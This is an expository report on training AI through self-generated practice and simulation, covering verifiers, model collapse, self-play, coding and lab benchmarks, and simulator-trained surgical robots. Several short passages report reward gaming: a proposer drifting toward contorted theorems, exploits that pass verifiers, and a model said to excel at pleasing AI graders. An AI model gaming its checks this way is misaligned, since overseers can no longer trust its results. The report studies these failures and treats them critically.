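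A model can learn from its own work. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. Training it on all ten attempts would leave it about where it was, but training it on only the successful one makes success more likely next time. The model learns which attempt was right from the verifier.

### When the verifier is wrong

Let s be the share of attempts that are right, r the share of right attempts that the verifier passes, and f its false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that it passes. The share of wrong examples in the training data is then

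(1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + sr].

If the verifier passes 90% of right attempts, the results are:

| Attempts that are right | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% wrong | 5% wrong | 18% wrong |
| 10% | 9% wrong | 33% wrong | 67% wrong |
| 1% | 52% wrong | 85% wrong | 96% wrong |

If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, those errors do little harm on problems that the model solves half the time. But on problems the model solves once in a hundred attempts, most of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. This matters because a model has the most to learn from the problems it rarely solves.

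The formula also treats f as fixed. But if one trick passes every time, training makes that trick more common and f rises, much as the Tartu driving policy learned to steer round the end of the red-light line. If the wrong answers that pass are wrong in different ways, the model may still learn mainly from what the right ones have in common.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the available checks by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. It reports that systems have improved themselves most where the checks are strongest. This is a reading of the literature and not a controlled comparison, but some of the cited studies are direct tests. One found that language models without outside feedback largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. Another, on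 literary translation, found that revision by nine models improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original.

### Model collapse

Training on generated text can degrade a model when no verifier checks that text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text to replace them, trained a new copy on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church building with a list of differently coloured jackrabbits.

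When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first, because a finite sample tends to leave them out of the next model's training data. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve. The usual estimate of the variance is too low by 1% on average, so after 100 generations the expected variance is 37% of the original.

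Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not normally throw away their old data. A simple case shows why this matters. Each generation estimates an average from a batch of data, and each new batch adds a random error with variance σ². If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after n generations the variance is nσ². If developers keep all the batches, including the original real one, the nth batch has only 1/n of the weight, so its error adds only σ²/n². The total is

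σ²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ², however many generations there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for linear regression and found that keeping the old data also prevented collapse in small language models and image generators.

To improve the model rather than just limit the damage, a verifier has to separate good output from bad. Chen and colleagues blame weak checks for model collapse and for a related problem, in which a model's outputs become too alike.

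### Models that set their own problems

A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. Proposer–solver training tries to avoid this by rewarding one model for setting problems and another for solving them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model played both roles, inventing small programming puzzles whose answers a computer could find by running the code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied proposer–solver training to mathematics without an independent way to check answers, and took the solver's most common answer as correct. As the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

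Training can stall even when every answer is checked perfectly. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They started with a sample of 5,000 problems and removed those that another model judged impossible to prove because of a mistake in translating them into Lean, which left 3,323 targets. For each unsolved target, a proposer wrote an easier, related theorem for the solver to practise on.

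Earlier systems mostly rewarded the proposer based only on how often the solver succeeded. Bailey and colleagues found that, over a long run, a proposer trained this way learned to write problems that were difficult but not useful. More and more of its theorems had conclusions that strung alternatives together with "or", until more than 80% of them did. The solver stopped learning from these contorted problems. Liu and colleagues had described the same outcome when a proposer drifted towards trivial problems.

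Bailey and colleagues added a third role, a guide that scored each proposed theorem from 0 to 1 for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward became

(1 − s) × g,

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded and g is the guide's score. Theorems that nobody solved earned nothing, and neither did the easiest 30%. With the guide, the fitted curve of problems solved levelled off 7% higher than with the best ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts each.

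That comparison favours the small model, which had made eight attempts at each target in every round, or about 1,600 in all, and had trained on its successes. The result shows that self-play can keep making progress on a chosen set of problems, but not that the small model would be better at new ones. The researchers also contributed some judgement by reading the generated theorems during a long trial run and rewriting the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw.

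Outside mathematics and programming, developers can sometimes make answers checkable by starting from the answer. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave a model an answer, such as a person's name, and had it search for facts and write a question with that answer. The same model then had to answer the question using only the documents found in that search, mixed with some irrelevant ones. The researchers discarded the questions it failed as probably faulty and had it try the rest again from scratch with a search engine. Training this way improved results on several question-answering benchmarks. A question that passes the check may still have a second correct answer, and the method depends on somebody supplying answers worth finding.

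### Why software is a favourable case

A practice environment for programming has very little to imitate, unlike a surgical simulator, which has to imitate tissue. It can be a copy of a project's files on an isolated machine, with the same compiler and test programs that engineers use, so the per-step error in the simulation lemma is close to zero. Developers can reset the copy in seconds and run thousands of copies at once. Old bug reports also provide ready-made tasks, because the project's history contains both the fix and the tests that confirmed it.

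The remaining errors are mostly in the choice of tasks and the marking. SWE-bench Verified, a set of such repairs that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company dropped it because some of its tests were faulty and solutions had leaked into models' training data. Some tests were too narrow and others too wide. A narrow test might require one particular way of writing the repair, while a wide one might check for behaviour that wasn't in the bug report. Both kinds can fail good repairs, and a model that trains on them learns to guess what the tester had in mind.

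### Copies of a workplace

Developers have extended this approach from code to whole offices. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a well-documented example, although it was built for testing rather than training. It simulates the internal network of a small software firm, with code, shared documents, a task tracker and a chat program in which language models play the colleagues. A typical task might require finding a file, asking a colleague for a missing detail and updating a spreadsheet. Programs then check the files and messages for evidence that the system completed each stage, and give partial credit.

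The software in a simulated office can be real, but the work is simplified. Each task has a goal written in advance so that the grader can check the result. Real requests are often vague, and an experienced employee knows when to ask questions and when the request itself is a mistake. Simulated colleagues have the same limits as other simulated people. For example, they don't remember a promise that the worker broke last month. The environment also disappears when the task ends, so a hasty repair that passes the tests gets full marks even if it would make later changes difficult.

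These omissions may help explain why high benchmark scores don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its own index of benchmark results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, and although it fits what one would expect from practising on tasks with explicit goals and automatic marking, nobody has shown that such practice was the cause.

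### How long a task models can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which reported METR's first results, estimated the longest horizon at about an hour as of March 2025 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models have improved a great deal since March 2025.

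A model with a horizon of an hour fails half the tasks of that length, so the horizon does not mean that it can replace an employee for an hour. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is shorter. The tasks are largely software tasks, so the horizon mostly describes work where practice most resembles the job. METR also lists 16 features that make work messy, such as the lack of a clear measure of progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites an average score of only about 3.7 on this list for METR's original tasks.

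### Choosing experiments

Research judgement is a harder test, because scientists normally acquire it over years of seeing which ideas work. Jaffe and Sherburn tested one part of it, the ability to choose experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

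Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the best expert attempt on each task served as the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the processor time the model needed, so a multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

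The models' final scores, measured against the experts', have risen much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. Models are therefore reaching good solutions faster, but their final lead over the experts is not growing in proportion. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model solutions they classified contained a component new to the literature, and none of the experts' solutions did either.

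### Judging proposals

Models did much worse on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether they can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four experienced researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

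With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so doing well on those tests does not seem to make a model good at judging proposals.

These scores may understate the models' ability. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A researcher might prefer the proposal that usefully departs from the question.

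### Does fast feedback explain the difference?

On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data used to check progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions. Still, the best guess is that quick, explicit scores account for about half of the models' efficiency on these tasks.

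The models compensated by making their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. A model judging a pair of proposals in *TASTE* cannot make such tests because it has no chance to try anything.

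Models can also predict some results without running the experiment, at least when they have earlier results to work from. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the earlier results in the same run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, on a scale adjusted for how much scores usually changed. Random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.21. Recent models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

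Feedback is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two tests also require different kinds of judgement. *TasteVal* gives the model a problem, whereas *TASTE* has it judge which line of work is worth pursuing. Other evidence suggests that models find this second kind harder. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 model proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were much worse at anticipating the concrete approaches. A proposal better than anything published would also have scored badly on that measure.

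Choosing a question may be harder to learn partly because feedback is so slow. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that developers can delegate research tasks that aim to raise a number, but that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. In *TASTE*, the answer key is only opinion. Before discussion, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time, so a model could disagree with the key and be right. A fairer test would carry out both proposals in a sample of pairs and see whether the researchers or the models had picked the more useful one. This would probably take months per pair, whereas scoring a *TasteVal* solution typically takes less than ten minutes.

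## What simulation has taught surgical robots

Surgery combines several skills, and a simulator may teach some of them better than others. To remove a gallbladder through small cuts in the abdomen, a surgeon has to handle long instruments while watching a screen, and feel how hard they can pull on tissue before it tears. They have to identify the anatomy, including telling the duct from the artery when either is in an unusual place. They also have to do the steps in the right order, for example placing clips before cutting, and recover from problems such as a missed grasp or a bleeding artery.

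### Surgeons who practise in virtual reality

Hospitals used simulators to train people long before engineers used them to train surgical robots. When surgeons took up keyhole gallbladder removal in the 1980s, bile duct injuries rose internationally, which was a good reason to move some of the learning out of the operating theatre. Humm, Mohan and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance*, reviewed 18 randomized trials of virtual-reality practice for this operation and pooled the results of 15. Junior trainees did simple exercises, such as putting hoops on pegs, and often rehearsed the operation itself. Assessors then judged them as they removed a gallbladder from a patient or a pig, or worked on pig organs. Compared with no extra training, practice had these effects:

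| Measure | Trials | Trainees | Effect of practice (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSATS score | 3 | 97 | 6.2 points higher (3.8 to 8.4) |
| GOALS score | 3 | 113 | 0.9 points higher (−0.3 to 2.1) |
| Time taken | 8 | 217 | 8.4 minutes shorter (3.6 to 13.1) |

Assessors use the OSATS and GOALS scales to mark several aspects of an operation from 1 to 5. Practice clearly raised scores on only one of them, which is odd because the two usually agree closely. The trials were also small, the trainees knew which group they were in, and some simulator groups received extra teaching. Still, the effect on errors could be large. In one trial, 13 residents removed gallbladders from patients for the first time, and those who had practised made an average of 28 errors per operation, compared with 86 for the others.

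Humm and colleagues found no significant difference between virtual reality trainers and box trainers, in which trainees use real instruments inside a physical box. Much of the benefit may therefore come from getting used to the instruments, which doesn't require a realistic simulation of the body.

Practice in simulation did not clearly improve how trainees handled tissue. Humm and colleagues suggest this could be because trainees felt no resistance from the simulated tissue. But in the only trial they discuss where the simulator provided resistance, the untrained group scored higher than the trained group on depth perception, use of both hands and efficiency. Inaccurate resistance may be worse than none, though the trial included only 30 people, too few to settle the question.

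*Transferability of Simulation-Based Training in Laparoscopic Surgeries* (Spiliotis, Spiliotis and Palios, 2020) reviewed 18 trials that tested trainees in real operating theatres. Simulator practice generally made them faster and more accurate, and in a trial of hernia repair it also reduced complications. It did not clearly help them hold the camera for another surgeon, even in a trial where they had improved at this on a simulator. In another trial, 20 residents each performed five gallbladder removals. Those whose training had included simulation did better in the first four, but the groups did not differ significantly in the fifth. Simulation may have given them a head start that the others made up after a few operations.

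The evidence from knee surgery is weaker. *Can Virtual Reality Simulation Trainers Provide Transferable Skills in Knee Arthroscopy?* (George, Poomalai et al., 2025) found nine studies, only one of which tested trainees on live patients. In a trial of 17 beginners, those trained on a physical model did about as well on the virtual simulator as those trained on the simulator itself, but the simulator group took twice as long on the physical model. The physical model seems to have taught something that the simulator did not.

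### Who moves the instruments

News about "robot surgery" often describes machines that make no decisions. According to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, but a surgeon controls every movement. The surgeon watches a video feed and moves the robot's arms remotely. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* notes that most commercial systems still have no autonomy.

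The same is true of the humanoid robots that operated on live pigs in 2026. The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* reports that the robots' delayed responses and short reach hampered the surgeons controlling them. In practice drills, trainees and experienced surgeons worked faster with standard equipment. These tests evaluated the hardware, so they provide no evidence about whether a machine can learn to perform surgery.

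In autonomous surgery, a policy chooses the movements. In mixed arrangements, a surgeon decides the next step and a policy carries it out. Remotely operated robots are still important for training these policies because they can record a surgeon's movements along with the video.

### SimRetract: taking over a retractor

In open surgery, the surgeon often pulls tissue aside with a retractor, a metal tool with a hooked end, and then hands it to an assistant to hold. In October 2026, a Harvard team reported in *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) that it had trained a robot arm to take over the retractor without any real demonstrations of the task. The arm has to hold the retractor steady as well as grasp it, because if the tool shifts as the surgeon lets go, the tissue slides back into the way.

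The team generated the demonstrations with a program that knew the simulated retractor's exact position. The program had 432 possible grasps for each of 500 positions, but only 5.9% of all the grasps passed a test in simulated physics. A simulated hand held the retractor on a kind of spring, so a clumsy approach would push it out of place. The program produced 500 complete demonstrations, plus 1,000 recoveries in which it knocked the arm several centimetres off course and planned a new path to the retractor.

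The policy received colour and depth images from a camera on the robot's wrist, masked to black out everything except the retractor. It also received the robot's joint positions and the direction the retractor's flat shaft faced. Two surgeons then tested the robot on a phantom, a physical model of an abdomen. Each chose 25 positions for the retractor and held it in each one while the robot approached.

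The robot grasped the retractor in 45 of the 50 trials and preserved the retraction in 39. With so few trials, the true rate of preserving it could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%. The team also trained versions that each lacked one part of the design:

| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped in reality | Retraction preserved in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |
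| No recoveries | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| No smoothing of movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| No straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| Half the retractor positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |

Wang and colleagues masked out the background in both simulated and real images, rather than randomizing the simulated background, so that the real images looked more like the simulated ones. Without the mask, performance fell by 6 percentage points in simulation and 68 in reality. The policy's input images then included the surroundings, and the simulator contained no phantom, surgeon or operating room.

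A developer who had tested only in simulation could easily have left the mask out. Across the eight versions in the main comparison, simulated and real grasp rates correlated at only about 0.3. The simulator also predicted poorly whether a grasp would preserve the retraction. For example, the version without a straight final approach moved the retractor's tip by a median of 5.5 mm in simulation, slightly less than the full design's 6.7 mm. On the real robot, that version preserved the retraction less than half as often as the full design.

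The team could leave soft tissue out of the simulator because the surgeon had already decided where to place the retractor and how hard to pull. The robot only had to learn to grasp a rigid object without disturbing it. It also preserved the retraction in 64% of trials with another flat-sided retractor and 50% with a round-handled one, neither of which it had seen before.

However, SimRetract did not learn everything from simulation. It started from π0, a general-purpose robot policy that its developers had trained on a large collection of recordings from many kinds of robot (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*). On the real robot, the mask came from a general-purpose image model trained on real pictures.

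The team also trained ACT, a much smaller model that does not start from a pretrained policy, on the same synthetic demonstrations. It grasped the retractor in 52% of simulated trials and 48% of real ones, and preserved the retraction in 16%. ACT's grasp rate fell only slightly in real trials, but it had not learned the task well in simulation. Pretraining may therefore have helped π0 learn precise movements more than it helped with transfer, although the difference in size could also explain the result.

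### Simulator-trained policies in a live pig

Yonghao Long and colleagues (2025) tried policies trained in simulation on a live animal. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) says they trained the policies by reinforcement learning in a surgical simulator called SurRoL. According to CUHK in Touch's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), the policies had no further training in the physical world. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer.

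This system's policy also did not have to interpret raw images. CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* describes how vision models first convert the camera image into the kind of physical quantities the simulator provides. The policy then plans a movement, and a conventional controller carries it out, using the camera to correct small errors.

The team tested the system on pig stomachs outside the body and on one live pig weighing about 30 kg, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery*. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips in the live pig. These are useful jobs for an assistant, and the robot's success shows that simulated practice can transfer to living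 tissue. But a test on one live animal can't show how reliable the system is, and the robot did not carry out the main steps of an operation.

### Gallbladders outside the body

The best-known system that autonomously performs a main step of an operation was trained on real tissue. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to clip and cut the duct and artery of gallbladders removed from pigs. The training data consisted of about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders, according to the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025).

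SRT-H uses two policies. One looks at the scene and chooses an instruction in words, such as the next task or "move the left gripper closer to me". The other turns the instruction into movements. To provide examples of recovery, the researchers put the robot in a bad position, such as the one after a missed grasp, and showed it how to continue.

The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It completed 17 steps on each and corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. If each step had a 95% success rate and the robot could not correct itself, only 42% of procedures would succeed.

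The robot did not free the gallbladder from the liver, so it did not perform a full operation. It worked on tissue outside the body, which doesn't bleed or move as a patient breathes. It succeeded in all eight attempts, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%.

### Learning from surgical video

Collecting 18,000 demonstrations takes a lot of work. Researchers could use ordinary surgical videos instead if they can fill in the missing movement data. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the movements by fitting a computer model of the instrument to each frame. The estimates were off by 6 mm on average for a needle driver and nearly 10 mm for scissors.

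They combined these videos with accurate recordings of a robot working on phantoms, trained three types of policy, and tested each policy 20 times in each setting. Adding 500 videos to 500 phantom demonstrations raised the average success rate at picking up a needle by 29 percentage points on pig liver and gallbladder. For cutting the duct or artery, adding 700 videos raised success by 42 points on excised gallbladders with normal anatomy and 23 points on more difficult ones. The cutting task was a relatively favourable test because the videos came from the SRT-H project and so showed the same kind of tissue.

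Doubling the phantom demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 made policies slightly better on the phantom but worse on tissue. Policies trained only on the phantom often misjudged depth or targeted the wrong tube. They could learn from the phantom how to move the scissors, but not what the right tube looks like in a real animal.

The estimated movements were also useful, despite their errors. In the needle task, adding the videos improved success on tissue by 16.7 points when the policies learned from the estimates, but by only 2.5 points when all the movements were set to zero. The policies could probably benefit from inaccurate estimates because they could learn precise movement from the accurate phantom recordings.

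### Appendectomies in live rabbits

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported that a policy had removed the appendix from live rabbits. They had recorded surgeons' movements with small sensors on ordinary hand-held instruments. They wanted more precision than video could provide, because a depth error of 2.7 mm was enough to stop their simulated robot from lifting the appendix.

One team first recorded 533 demonstrations on rabbit cadavers and built a simulator from depth images of the same scene. They gave the simulator's six soft organs typical stiffness values, without fitting them to the animals. They then compared 31 policy designs in the simulator, running each for 16 episodes of 15 seconds. The best design lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed its instrument on the tissue in 13 of its 16 episodes.

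Without the simulator, a simpler test would have misled Yee and colleagues. Developers often choose a design by checking how closely it predicts the movements in recordings it has not seen. These predictions became slightly more accurate as the team let training adjust more of the network that processed the images. But the share of simulated episodes in which the robot strained dangerously against the opening in the abdomen rose from 6% to 69%. Like the learned simulator Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, this one could help developers compare designs even without predicting exactly how well they would work. With 16 episodes per design, though, it could distinguish only designs that differed a lot.

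The team then discarded the cadaver-trained policy and trained the chosen design again on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, about 135 minutes in total. In most of these, the surgeon rehearsed the movements without switching on the cutting current. The surgeon cut through the appendix only in the last demonstration on each animal.

Starting from the cadaver-trained policy helped only when live data were scarce. With a quarter of the live demonstrations, it reduced the prediction error from 1.41 to 1.22. With half of them it made no difference, and with all of them it reduced the error only from 1.17 to 1.16. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for living tissue must be trained on data from living tissue. This evidence is incomplete because prediction error had already been a poor predictor of behaviour in their simulator. Policies with and without cadaver training also passed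 the same further checks on recordings, but the team did not compare them in animals.

The policy completed the operation in three of four new rabbits, taking between 15 and 34 seconds. In the fourth, the robot's controller stopped one arm because of its position at the handover, before the policy acted, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later.

In the three successes, the surgeon still placed the instruments, pressed a key to select the phase the policy would carry out, and could take over at any time. The team had trained a network to recognize the phase from video, but during these operations its output matched the surgeon's choice only 25% of the time.

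### Which parts of the skill came from simulation

Simulation has helped surgical robots most with handling instruments. Through simulation, the Harvard robot learned to grasp a retractor, and Long's robot learned to place clips in a living animal. In both cases, other models first reduced the camera image to something close to the simulator's. Virtual-reality practice also seems to help people most with this skill.

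If these robots have any feel for tissue, it has come mainly from real tissue. The policies in SimRetract and the rabbit study get no force measurements, so they can judge how the tissue is responding only by sight and position. Yee and colleagues consider transfer from simulated soft tissue still unreliable, and used their simulated organs to choose a design rather than train it.

Reading anatomy has also depended on real images. The order of an operation's steps is easy to write down, and a simulator could teach it. The hard part is recognizing which step the operation has reached. On the cadaver rig, the rabbit team's network had typically, within about 11 seconds, classified the operation as already in its final phase. SRT-H could follow the sequence without a surgeon's help, but it had learned to do so from thousands of demonstrations on real organs.

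How well a robot can be trained to rescue an operation depends on what has gone wrong. Training on synthetic recoveries taught the SimRetract policy to correct a poor approach and more than doubled how often it preserved the retraction. A missed grasp is also easy to stage on real tissue, as the SRT-H team did. Severe bleeding is much harder to stage or simulate. The SRT-H team imitated blood with red dye, which changed what the robot saw but did not keep flowing as blood would from a torn artery. None of these experiments tested whether a policy could stop a real bleed.

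## Laboratory skill: text, simulation and real experiments

A surgeon usually sees at once when a vessel starts to bleed, but a biologist who makes a mistake on Monday may not find out until Thursday, when the cells have died or the DNA turns out to have the wrong sequence. By then, any of a dozen steps could have caused the failure.

Laboratory work involves at least four skills. Planning means choosing an experiment, its materials and its method. Handling is the physical work, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid or keeping bacteria out of a dish of cells. Noticing means recognizing that something has gone wrong, and troubleshooting means finding the cause and fixing it.

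Laboratory skills take very different amounts of time to learn. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 2026) estimates that a beginner learns manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without. Learning to run a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognize common failures. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. These estimates are judgements based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not measurements.

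### Which skills can be learned outside a laboratory

Text can teach much of how to plan experiments, because scientists publish their methods and the reasons for them. But an AI model that knows the facts may still choose the wrong experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. It marked the answers to 20 such tasks against what the laboratory actually decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria.

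The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they already had the relevant knowledge. Like Collins's laser builders, they seem to have lacked a sense of which facts mattered. The test may be somewhat unfair, since an equally good plan would lose marks if it differed from the laboratory's. Records of past decisions could also serve as training data, but laboratories rarely publish them.

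Handling takes physical practice. A person can read that a sample needs gentle handling, but reading doesn't teach them what that feels like. Some of the practice can take place in simulation. World Labs' robots learned to move test tubes this way, but a test tube is rigid, and its contents often matter more than the tube itself.

Recordings can teach an AI to notice warning signs if they include enough failures. Published images usually show experiments that worked, which creates the same problem as training a surgical simulator only on experts' successes. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test in November 2026 that uses raw data from 100 routine tasks, partly because images selected for papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results. Cameras can't record some warning signs. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, based on interviews with biologists,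 mentions the faint smell of a contaminated culture before anything looks wrong under a microscope.

For troubleshooting, text covers failures that somebody has already explained. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. The cause of a new failure may not be in any record, so someone has to change one thing at a time and see what happens. A simulator can help with this only if its builders included the cause.

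### Why cells are harder to simulate than robot arms

Engineers can describe a robot arm with a few dozen numbers and measure nearly all of them. The racing drone Swift needed 17 numbers. A dish may hold millions of cells, each with thousands of kinds of molecule, and nobody can measure them all without destroying the cells. Two dishes that look the same can behave differently because one batch of a reagent is older or one incubator runs half a degree warm.

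Small errors also grow. A single stray bacterium that divides every half-hour has about 17 million descendants after 12 hours. To predict whether a culture will survive, a simulator would need data on whether that bacterium got in, and the biologist may see no sign of it until the next morning.

Virtual-cell models are learned simulators designed to predict part of what cells do. Typically, biologists switch off a gene or add a drug, measure how active thousands of genes are in many individual cells, and train a neural network to predict the change. A good model could help a researcher decide which genes to test first.

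The model would be much less useful for teaching bench work. Gene activity is not the same as the health of a culture, and the model receives no information about how somebody held a pipette or how long a sample stood on the bench. The usual measurement destroys the cell, so the training data are snapshots of different cells rather than a record of one cell changing over time. The data also come mostly from competent laboratories, so they include few beginners' mistakes. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that models have to become more complex as experiments do, and that training data are scarce.

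Single molecules are easier to predict than whole cells, but the predictions still need checking in the laboratory. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. Computational screening narrowed these to 211, and laboratory tests showed that 17 of them (8%) bound their target as strongly as intended.

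### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on whether text from AI can replace laboratory experience comes from a randomized trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

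Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no protocols and no help with the science. They had to work out which materials and equipment to use, and could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

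The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate on its own, formed the core workflow. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the paper give these success rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
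| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the core workflow with the internet alone, and four did with AI. The planned test of whether the AI group did better gave a P value of 0.759. This means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three-quarters of the time. But if two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

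The trial was much less informative than its size suggests, because so few people finished. When Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants, they assumed that 19% would complete the workflow without AI and 40% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% actually finished without AI, which left the trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, or about 12% finishing with AI. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the completion rate to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect about one time in four.

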